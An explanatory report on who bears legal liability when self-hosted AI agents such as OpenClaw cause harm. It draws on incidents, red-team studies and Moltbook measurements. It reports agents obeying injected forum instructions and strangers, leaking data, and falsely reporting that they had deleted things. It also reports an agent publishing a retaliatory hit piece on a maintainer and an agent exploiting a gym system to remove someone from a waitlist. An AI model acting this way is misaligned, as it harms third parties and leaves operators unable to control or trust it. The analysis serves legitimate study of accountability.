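# Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm on someone else's platform

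## The four parties and the chain of credentials

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each step. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. The agent acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. Since late 2025, many people have run agents at home, given them the logins to their own accounts, and let them act on other people's websites. Sometimes an agent causes harm there, for example by publishing a falsehood about a real person or deleting files. Courts do not accept software as a defendant, so the victim has to find a person or company that must pay, and it is often unclear who that is.

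Four parties are usually candidates for liability. The model provider is the company that trains the language model and offers it as a service or as downloadable weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. The harness developer is whoever writes and distributes the harness, a program around the model that gives it memory, tools, schedules and permissions. This may be a company, a foundation or a group of volunteers. The operator, or owner, is the person or firm that starts an agent and gives it goals and logins. The platform host runs the site or service on which the agent posts or acts.

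A chain of owner credentials links the four parties. These are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to act under its operator's accounts. Each party controls part of the chain and sees little of the rest.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a widely used harness. Its developer is a non-profit with business backers, and its founder works for a model provider. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before he gave it its present name at the end of January 2026. It is free, and its licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. OpenAI was still paying for his use of language models in late October, according to *OpenClaw creator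 Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026). The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, with changes to installation, memory, security and collaboration (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026). The software company Red Hat became a corporate sponsor of the foundation in September (Watt, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*, 2026).

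Moltbook is a forum modeled on Reddit where agents post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it on 10 March and still runs it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. *Claws and Effect*, by Forrest and Caravello of the law firm Paul, Weiss, pointed out in the forum's first days that people could get around the rule against human posting by telling their agents what to post, or by copying the agents' sign-up steps and posting themselves. Security failures in those early weeks also let outsiders take over other people's agents.

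### One post, from goal to publication

The operator begins by installing OpenClaw on their own computer, which is called self-hosting. The foundation supplies the code but does not run the copy, so it cannot stop an action in progress. The operator connects OpenClaw to a language model, usually one that a provider runs on its servers, and to a messaging app such as WhatsApp, through which they give orders. They also give it the logins it needs. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the credentials for messaging channels and the model provider are stored in files on the operator's disk. At this stage, the operator can see everything and can stop everything by withholding a login. When an outside service later receives the login, the sign-in appears to come from its own customer.

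The agent's memory is stored on the same disk, in plain text files. According to OpenClaw, the system has no hidden state, meaning the model carries over from one session to the next only what the harness has saved. An operator can read the files to see what information the agent had, which makes them useful to an investigator. But the operator can also edit them, so they are somewhat weak as proof.

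Next the harness runs the model on a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with certain kinds of sign-in to Anthropic's models. On each run, the harness sends the model a fixed prompt to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If the file is empty, the harness skips the run. If there is no file, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The operator can change the interval, confine runs to certain hours or switch them off. By default, the harness does not send the results of these runs to any messaging channel, and its chat window leaves out the scheduled prompts and any reply that only reports nothing to do. An agent on default settings can therefore run 48 times a day without the harness notifying its owner, though the full transcript on disk may still contain the turns left out of the chat window.

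The agent gets onto Moltbook through a skill, which is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. Anyone can publish one. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, a blog post from two days after the launch, walked through the procedure:

1. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's site. The agent downloads the skill from there and registers an account.
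2. The agent sends the owner a claim link.
3. The owner posts a tweet to verify that the agent is theirs.

The claim ties the agent to an account on X, formerly Twitter, which doesn't have to be in anyone's real name. By Moltbook's own count in June 2026, only 206,839 of its 2,895,874 registered agents, or about 7%, had a verified human. One person can also own many agents. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild*, a reprint of an Alan Turing Institute article, reports that an early investigation found only 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents.

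The skill also had the owner's agent add a line to its checklist telling it to fetch a file from moltbook.com every four hours or more and follow the instructions in it. Willison remarked that everyone had better hope the site's owner never abused this and no intruder ever got in. The arrangement also complicates the legal position, because a forum that writes instructions its visitors act on is doing more than hosting their posts.

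After the timer fires and the agent fetches the latest posts, the harness combines the standing instructions, memory files, checklist and forum content into one long text. It sends this to the model, which returns a next step, such as "publish this reply". The forum content may include prompt injection, which is text that someone places where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the assembly of context as a key point at which untrusted content can shape later actions. A provider that runs the model on its own servers receives the whole text. It can block the request, close the account, keep records and train the model to refuse. If the operator has downloaded the weights and runs the model at home, the provider can't see the text or intervene.

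The harness then carries out the step. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that, by default, commands for a single trusted operator run on the computer without an approval prompt, which the project calls an intentional design choice. Agents post to Moltbook through such commands. An operator can turn approvals on or confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine. The same document warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, and it advises operators to "assume the model can be manipulated". The project closes reports of prompt injection without action unless they also show a broken access rule or sandbox. In a lawsuit, a victim could cite this page as proof that the developer foresaw the danger and still shipped a permissive default, while the developer could cite it as a warning that the operator ignored.

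The evidence of what happened at this link is mostly in the interaction log, the time-stamped record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and outputs. OpenClaw writes session transcripts to the operator's disk and suggests deleting old ones that the operator does not need. It also lists a guide for operators on collecting evidence after a break-in. But the operator, who holds the best record of the agent's conduct, is a likely defendant. Jin and colleagues argue that ordinary logs are not enough to reconstruct a failure, and that an investigator needs a trace linking the user's instruction to the context the model received, the tools it called and the result.

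Finally, the host, Moltbook, receives the text with the agent's account key and publishes it. Moltbook can also delete the post or suspend the account. The operator does not control Moltbook's server records, so they are the best independent evidence that the post appeared, when, and from which account. The records do not show who wrote the post, because a post that a human dictated can look the same in them as one that the model composed.

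### Overlapping roles and further links

One company can hold several of these positions. Meta hosts Moltbook and also trains language models, so if an agent runs on a Meta model, Meta might have both the text that went into the model and the post that came out. A company that sells a finished agent built on its own model is both model provider and harness developer, and if it runs the agent on its own servers, it also has the transcripts. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services built on OpenClaw, in which a commercial supplier replaces the foundation and the home computer.

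Other parties can also be part of the chain. If the operator rents a server, the cloud host can switch it off. People who write skills may be careless or dishonest. Plugins are a deeper kind of add-on. Jin and colleagues note that they run without a sandbox in the same process as OpenClaw's central program, so a bad one can reach stored memory and connected accounts. They call the result a "many hands" problem, because a vague instruction, a poor plan by the model, a faulty plugin and a loose permission can each contribute to a message that should not have been sent. That is a point about ethics, though. Courts have long divided losses among several contributors, and the difficulty is more often proving what each one did.

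### Two invented harms

Two invented cases make the question easier to test. In both, a private individual runs OpenClaw on a home computer, using a model that a large provider serves over the internet. The owner has kept the default settings and linked the agent to a forum much like Moltbook.

In Harm A, somebody else's agent plants a post on the forum. The post falsely accuses a named local tradesman of taking deposits and disappearing, and instructs any agent that reads it to spread the warning. The owner's agent reads it during a scheduled run at night and publishes the accusation as fact under its own account. Customers see the accusation and cancel, and the tradesman loses $40,000 of work. Nobody can find the person behind the planted post. The owner first learns of this when the tradesman writes to complain.

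In Harm B, the same agent holds its owner's login to a shared folder on a cloud-storage service, which is the platform host this time. The owner asks it to free up some space, and it deletes a family archive of scanned letters and photographs that belongs to another user of the folder, a stranger to the owner. The stranger pays a specialist $3,000 to restore the archive. No attacker is involved. The request was vague, the login was valid, and the storage service carried out a command that the login entitled the agent to give. The stranger never agreed to give an agent access to the folder. Jin and colleagues call this asymmetric consent, in which one account holder connects the agent and everyone who shares the space bears the risk. A lawyer may charge more than $3,000 to sue for the loss.

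### What a court would ask

A legal duty is an obligation that a court will enforce. Contractual duties generally bind only the people who made the contract. The tradesman and the stranger have no contract with the agent's owner or the makers of its software, so they have to rely on duties that the law imposes on everybody.

The most general of these is the duty to take reasonable care, and breaking it and causing harm can make someone liable for negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them this duty, took less care than a sensible person would have, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. In Harm B, the parties would argue about whether the defendant should have switched on approval prompts, given how likely a wrong deletion was, how bad it would be, and how much trouble the prompts would have been. A negligence claim would be harder in Harm A, because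 courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The tradesman would more naturally sue for defamation, which is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The keeper of a tiger pays for a mauling however good the cage was, and in many places the manufacturer of a defective product pays for the injury it causes even if nobody was careless. The victim must still prove the harm, its cause and, for a product, the defect. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer pays when a delivery driver runs somebody over on his rounds, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is based on the worker being a person who can commit a wrong, which an AI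 agent is not, although owners use agents much as employers use staff.

To decide causation, a court first asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In Harm A, this does little to narrow the list of defendants, because the accusation would not have appeared from that account if any one of the model, the harness, the owner's login or the forum had been missing. The second test, whether the link between the conduct and the harm is close enough for liability to be fair, therefore matters more. Judges consider what the defendant could have foreseen and whether someone else's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. The planted post looks like such an act, but the trick is hard to call unforeseeable when the harness developer describes it in its own documentation.

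The law also distinguishes a speaker, who chooses the words and is responsible for them, from a host, which provides the place where others speak. Many countries give hosts intermediary immunity, a rule that shields them from liability for what their users post, sometimes with conditions. The distinction assumes that each post has a user who meant to say it. In Harm A, the owner never saw the words, and another company's model composed them. If the forum's own skill had sent the agent back to read and reply, as Moltbook's did in January 2026, the tradesman could argue that the forum also contributed to the post.

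## What incident reports show about who was in control

Several incidents from 2026 resemble Harm A or Harm B closely enough to show how much a victim can find out about who was in control. Control can fail at four points. The operator may set a careless goal, or hand over a login that permits more than the job needs. The model may take a step nobody asked for. The host may leave its site open to abuse. Different parties are responsible for these failures, and often more than one occurs, so a victim who wants to sue has to work out which ones happened.

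### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The best documented case is an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a shared program. Most of what the public knows comes from four blog posts, beginning with Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

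In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make Matplotlib slightly faster on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review each other's changes. The account used the name MJ Rathbun, and Willison noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile that hinted at OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request because the project required a human who understood the code to vouch for every change, and had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists agents opening requests or posting comments on their own as an unacceptable use of AI.

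The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. By his account, the post presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. The agent also linked to the post under the closed request, where anyone following the project would see it.

A second post from the same account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the steps. The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions with GitHub's command-line tool. It compared its own rejected change, a 36% speed-up, with one of his that the project had accepted, a 25% speed-up. It wrote the attack, published it through GitHub's free web hosting, and commented on the closed request, deleting and reposting the comment because the first link was wrong. These steps are useful evidence because they can be checked against GitHub's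 records. The motives given in the post, such as fighting discrimination, are much weaker evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any act afterwards.

Shambaugh discovered the attack himself and bore the loss, mainly to his reputation and time. He spent hours that day writing a reply. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He does not describe any lost income, so his loss is harder to quantify than the tradesman's $40,000. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

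For days nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh asked its owner to contact him, anonymously if they liked. Robert Lehmann, who had answered Shambaugh's call for forensic tools, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. This pattern is good evidence that software was running without much human attention but, as Shambaugh acknowledged, it can't show what instructions the software had.

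### The operator's version

The operator then came forward, still anonymously, and Shambaugh published extracts from their statement. The operator had run OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from their own files, and had given the agent its own accounts. They had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The separate accounts protected the operator's personal data, and they also meant that the agent's GitHub login did not lead back to a named person.

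The agent was meant to find bugs in scientific software and submit fixes. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders and to blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said that when the agent told them about the criticism, they wrote only "you should act more professional". They left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

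Between two clear denials, the statement as Shambaugh reproduces it includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" has probably dropped out, and Shambaugh reads it that way, but a lawyer can't cross-examine its anonymous author to confirm this.

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-text file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it is right. It also has rules against leaking private information and being an asshole, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file has no instruction to attack anyone, and it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

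It is unclear who wrote all of the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like a model's prose. The goal may therefore have come from both a person who wrote the first draft and software that changed it with that person's permission. This is a problem for the operator too, who chose to run an agent that could rewrite its own instructions and did not track the changes.

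Shambaugh gave odds on three explanations:

- **The agent wrote and published the attack without direction (75%).** It did the research and writing faster than a person could have, the prose was typical of a model, and it had already been publishing posts and code through the same tools.
- **The operator ordered or approved it (20%).** The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, waited six days to come forward, and may have made up the whole account.
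- **There was no agent, only a person posing as one (5%).** Nobody had seen an attack of this kind before, and one early study estimated that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity.

He fairly warns that targeted harassment is now easy whether or not a person directs it, and argues that the answer therefore matters less than people think. It still matters a good deal for liability. If the operator ordered the post, they are responsible for it much as if they had typed it. If they did not, the complaint against them is carelessness, based on a combative personality file, no review before publication, and six days of inaction. The model provider's role would also come under more scrutiny, though the victim does not even know which provider's model wrote the post.

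The agent's account also posted what amounted to a version of the autonomy defence, the argument that a defendant is not liable because the AI acted on its own. According to the comment, the operator gave guidance only after the attack, and a boss who corrects an employee afterwards bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand". In a negligence claim, the lack of earlier guidance would more likely count against the operator. The account also claimed in the comment that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh sensibly put little weight on it.

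Better evidence may no longer exist. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and rented server. The interaction log was probably lost too, unless the operator kept a copy. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub's, and he asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The model providers may hold some of the text sent to their models, but a victim would first have to find out which ones to ask. A large company is easier to identify. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nobody could have sent Rathbun's operator such a request without knowing who they were.

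On the available evidence, the loss of control came from the agent's goal and the model's behaviour. The operator wanted the agent to write blog posts and comments, so its permissions were not obviously too broad for the job. GitHub's security did not fail.

### A place on a waitlist

The person who started the agent in the Australian fitness-class case told the story himself. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, identifies him as Andrew Bird, from Melbourne. According to Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, he asked OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular class. The agent found a flaw that let it book further ahead than the gym allowed.

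Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by the broadcaster ABC on what followed. The agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and said it had tested this on the person in first place, who was now off the list. Information Age reports that when Bird asked the agent to undo the change, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

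The agent does not seem to have needed a special login. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the flaw as a missing safeguard that let one user cancel another's reservation. Bird learned of the removal because the agent reported it to him. The stranger lost only a place in a queue, but would have had little reason to suspect an agent if Bird had kept quiet.

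Three of the four kinds of failure appear here. The host's system did not check whether a customer had the right to cancel. The model treated a question about what was possible as a reason to try it on a real person, without asking first. The goal was also careless, because nobody can go from fourth to first in a queue unless three other people lose their places or fall behind. Coverage of the case correctly stresses that Bird never asked the agent to remove anyone. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, made a similar distinction in a notice that described the removal as achieving the requested task in a way the user "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026).

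This case differs from Harm B, where the login entitled the agent to delete files. The gym presumably never meant to let customers remove each other from a waitlist, but its software didn't stop them. Bird could blame the gym for the missing safeguard, and the gym could reply that his agent should not have taken advantage of it.

### Moltbook's open database

On the forum Moltbook, an outsider could use an agent's account without its operator or the model doing anything. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a database that anyone on the internet could read and change. Wiz contacted Moltbook about it on 31 January 2026, three days after the site launched. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the work to AI.

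The database held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and about 1.5 million keys that agents used to sign in to the forum. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by altering one. Some of the private conversations contained keys to OpenAI's services, so one host's mistake also exposed accounts elsewhere. The forum's staff fixed the problem in several rounds over about three hours. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault.

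The owners whose keys and addresses were exposed bore the risk, along with anyone a hijacked agent might have harmed. Wiz showed what an intruder could do but did not identify a victim. *Agents run amok*, from Okta, a company that sells login systems, gives the hypothetical example of someone taking over a popular agent to promote fraudulent cryptocurrency.

People have tried to profit from well-known agents. Within an hour or two of the Shambaugh story spreading on a programmers' forum, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, RATHBUN. Shambaugh describes it as a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which promoters talk up a price and then sell. He thinks opportunistic outsiders were behind it, though he considers profit from the coin a possible motive for the operator. A scam that uses an agent's name is therefore not enough to show that the agent's operator made money from it.

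The open database matters mainly because it makes Moltbook's server records from those first days much less reliable as evidence. If the accusation against the tradesman had appeared then, the agent's owner could have argued that anyone might have posted it with the agent's key or edited a harmless post into an accusation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as ambiguous identities and impersonation that attackers could carry out at scale.

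An intruder could also have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading. In Harm A, the tradesman would then have a direct complaint against the forum for leaving its posts open to tampering. A malicious skill gives an outsider similar influence without a break-in at the forum. The operator has usually installed the skill on their own machine, so attention shifts to how carefully they checked it and what the agent's permissions allowed the skill to do.

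### Deleted records and an unwanted promise

Permissions are central to two other incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted the production data of the software company PocketOS, the live records that its service depended on. This is close to Harm B, except that PocketOS was itself using the agent. Unlike the stranger in Harm B, a business in that position usually has contracts with the companies that supply its tools and store its data.

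Another agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos, Switzerland. Such a promise can cause a loss without a break-in or a false statement. If it binds the owner, they must pay for something they did not choose, and if it doesn't, the other side may have turned away a real sponsor. An agent needs only an email account to make one, and few people who give an agent access to their inbox think of it as giving the power to spend money. In both incidents, requiring human confirmation for deletions and promises of payment would have given a person the chance to stop the model before it caused a loss.

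### Gaps in the record

These cases do not show how often agents cause harm, and neither do incident databases, which mostly contain events that somebody noticed, understood and made public. Shambaugh was unusually well placed to do all three because he already followed OpenClaw, recognised the author as an agent, and had time to publish a reply the same day. If a tradesman lost customers over a post he never saw, there would be no record of it. Even a complete list of harms could not be turned into a rate, because there is no reliable count of agents running on home computers.

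Unreported cases may differ in kind from published ones. The Rathbun story was strange enough to attract readers. When an agent wrongly deletes data and the company restores it from a backup, the story is too ordinary to get much attention, and the company and its supplier may prefer to settle the matter privately. The public cases could therefore make agents look more aggressive than they usually are and leave out a larger number of dull, expensive mistakes.

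Several reports of an incident can also look like confirmation when they all rely on one person's account. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's first post, under a heading in which the agent "allegedly" published the attack. The ASD notice on the fitness class begins with the ABC's report, which relied on Bird and his exchange with the agent. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary and a notice that the page's contents should not be treated as the organisation's official view.

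Accounts of the incident differ in their details. The ABC passage that Schneier quotes describes the agent booking "several weeks in advance", while Sharma and Axios both wrote of months. Axios later wrote, in an article on liability, that the agent had bumped another person from the class, although that person had only been on the waitlist. These errors are small in a news story, but in a lawsuit, whether the person lost a confirmed booking or a place on the waitlist could decide whether they had lost anything worth compensating.

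The witnesses also have interests that could bias their accounts. Bird works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to Information Age. His account may still be true, but the gym's server records would be better evidence. Rathbun's operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh was the victim, though he published the activity data for others to check and set out the evidence against his preferred explanation.

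Some news coverage of the Shambaugh case was unreliable as evidence. The technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh, the victim, that he had never written or spoken. It later admitted that an AI tool had generated them and withdrew the article.

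## What experiments and measurements show about tracing an act to a person

The tradesman in Harm A starts with a post and an account name. To sue the agent's owner, he has to connect the account to a person, and then connect the post to something that person did or failed to do. Incident reports can't show how often this works, partly because in the best-known cases the operator eventually came forward. Researchers have studied the problem more systematically by staging failures in a laboratory, measuring activity on Moltbook and checking what developers publish.

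### A laboratory test of six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with stored files, a memory and access to email. Owners, strangers and other agents could message it on Discord, a chat service. The agents could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. Four of them used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

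The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who did not own them, including requests to run commands and transfer files. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another disclosed a Social Security number and bank details that the team had placed in a fictional owner's mailbox.

Agents also misreported what they had done. One agent, Ash, wiped the email setup on its own machine at a stranger's request and reported that it had deleted her secret. Its owner found the message still in the online mailbox. An agent's account of its own actions is therefore weak evidence unless somebody checks it against another record. This is a problem in the fitness-class case, where much of the public story comes from what the agent told Andrew Bird.

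Another test, run after the two weeks ended, came close to Harm A. A researcher posing as Ash's owner had Ash email its contacts a false and serious accusation against an invented man. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researcher about it. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

The tradesman could use this result to show that the harm was foreseeable. A harness developer or model provider that knew of the study could hardly argue that nobody expected an agent to spread a stranger's accusation. But the study can't show that the agent in his case failed in the same way, or that the failure cost him $40,000. Two of the agents in the study, Doug and Mira, had the same owner and ran on the same model, yet when a researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. So even a careful re-run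 of the tradesman's case on the same software might not reproduce what happened that night.

The study also can't provide a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues set out to show that the weaknesses existed, not to count them, and did not write up every unsuccessful attempt. The agents refused some requests, including ones to publish a malicious broadcast on Moltbook, forge the sender of an email and alter stored messages. A court deciding a negligence claim would therefore learn very little from the study about how likely the harm was.

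The researchers let strangers message the agents, despite a warning in OpenClaw's documentation, and gave some agents administrator rights. The OpenClaw Foundation could argue that obedience to strangers was a documented result of a setup the owner chose, which would shift attention to the operator. It could also point to the later security changes in version 2.0.

Some failures originated with the model provider, where the agent's owner could not see the cause. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped partway through answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, with only the message "An unknown error occurred" on screen. The researchers traced the interruptions to Moonshot's service. An operator's interaction log would show that the agent stopped, but only the provider's records might show why.

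The agents were much less independent than their setup suggests. People initiated most of their actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and somebody had to restart them or prompt the agent by hand. Two agents once seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. If an owner can misread his own agents, an outsider who sees only the published posts will find it even harder to tell whether a person prompted them.

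### Human steering on Moltbook

Outsiders had little information for tracing Moltbook agents to their owners. Wiz found no limit on how quickly one person could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. Wiz calculated an average of 88 agents per owner, but that figure is misleading. In *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the site that includes the X account linked to each agent, Moltbook's founder had 2,328 agents, many of them for maintenance and testing, and the next largest owner had four.

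The two sources probably differ because they count different populations. Wiz counted every registration in the database, while De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only about 12% of registered agents had ever posted or commented. Many of the mass-registered agents may never have done either. This helps the tradesman a little, since an account that posts may be more likely to belong to someone with only a few agents, but he would still have to find out who is behind the X account.

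Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how many agents people were steering. Because of OpenClaw's timer, an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who keeps prompting it should make those intervals less regular. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days and, for each author with at least five posts, divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores above 1, even though its average gap is also four hours.

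Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 authors who had posted enough to score, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group and 29.9% were in between. The other 82% of authors had posted too little. Shambaugh's figure of 54% for people pretending to be bots probably comes from this study. If so, it overstates the result, because Li counted authors rather than activity, and a person who tells a real agent what to post is not pretending to be one.

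Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. His main check used a shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed a new key. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that people who were actively prompting their agents had come back first. Elsewhere he contradicts this, writing that the scheduled agents resumed before their owners because they needed no manual reconfiguration. He also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An opposing lawyer would emphasize both problems.

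Irregular timing can also come from a script, a short program that posts in bulk. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, with bursts of actions less than a second apart separated by long idle gaps. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, too fast for anyone to do by hand. Li's test would tend to label this pattern as human influence. Somebody presumably set the script running, so the label is right in a sense, but it doesn't show that a person chose the words of any particular post.

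The same study found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions stopped acting within its 40-day window. The account may well be inactive by the time the tradesman finds a lawyer, and its owner may have deleted the log without thinking of a lawsuit.

Evidence that several accounts worked together has similar limits. Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in the first part of Li's data. Their comments on the same post were a median of 12 seconds apart, which Li took as proof that one person controlled all four. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and he accepted that several operators could have been involved. Li also found no author's name on 174,282 comments, or 39% of those he collected. If the accusation had been in one of these, the tradesman would have had to ask Moltbook even for the account's name.

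The forum's own checks would not have established who wrote the post. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, explains that agents had to solve a puzzle before posting, but a person could also solve it by hand or with a language model. The company analysed 228,684 posts from the forum's first seventeen days and found two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

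The company's count of harmful posts is more useful to the tradesman. A language model sorted the posts, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed those it labelled malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal logins. There were 3,378 of these, about 1.5% of the total. This is good evidence that anyone running Moltbook, or an agent on it, could have expected hostile posts like the one in Harm A. The headline figure of 18.28% is weaker evidence because most of it is merely manipulative language, the category in which the human reviewers disagreed with the model most often.

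In a civil case, the victim usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not. Li's 54.8% doesn't prove that the owner was involved in the accusation, even though it is over half. The figure describes a group of accounts during two unusual weeks, and courts are generally wary of deciding what one defendant did from a statistic about other people. The posting times of the account in question would be better evidence, especially if they matched the owner's log and Moltbook's server records.

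### What developers disclose

A victim who can't trace an agent from outside may need its developer to have made tracing possible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It records 45 pieces of information about each, drawn from public sources and emails with developers rather than from testing the products. Most of the 30 are commercial products, and OpenClaw is not included.

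For 21 of the agents, researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven developers published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognise their agent. Six agents used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could check that they came from it.

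In Harm B, the storage service could use a signature of this kind to tell that an agent, and not the owner in person, had sent the command to delete the archive. This would help the stranger rebut an owner who denied using an agent. The signature wouldn't show what the owner had asked for, so that evidence would have to come from the owner or the company running the agent.

Such evidence may be limited, and an operator may truthfully tell a court that they have no log. Of the 30 agents, ten gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions, and six gave only a summary of the model's reasoning. For many of the products sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

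Responsibility for safety is also hard to assign when control is split. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose customers build agents from its templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model, so each could plausibly blame the part the other controlled.

The index has eight safety entries for each of its 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 are empty. For 25 agents, the researchers found no published results from internal safety tests. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing, so a victim can't use the index to prove that a developer skipped its safety tests. A victim can use it to decide which internal documents to ask a court to make the developer hand over. The developer might reply that its silence was normal in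 the industry. That would help its case somewhat, though a court can find that a whole industry was careless.

### Accountability missing by design

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that missing records are sometimes only part of the difficulty. They say some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody who can answer for a harm, and that no amount of effort will change this while the arrangement lasts. They identified 20 contributing conditions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then turned each into a question, such as whether anyone can trace a bad outcome to a specific decision or person.

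They put the questions to OpenClaw and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. Several concern its basic design:

- Developers, model providers, plugin authors, platforms and operators all contribute, under a software licence that disclaims liability.
- Nobody has a central switch that can stop every copy.
- People can run agents without registering them.
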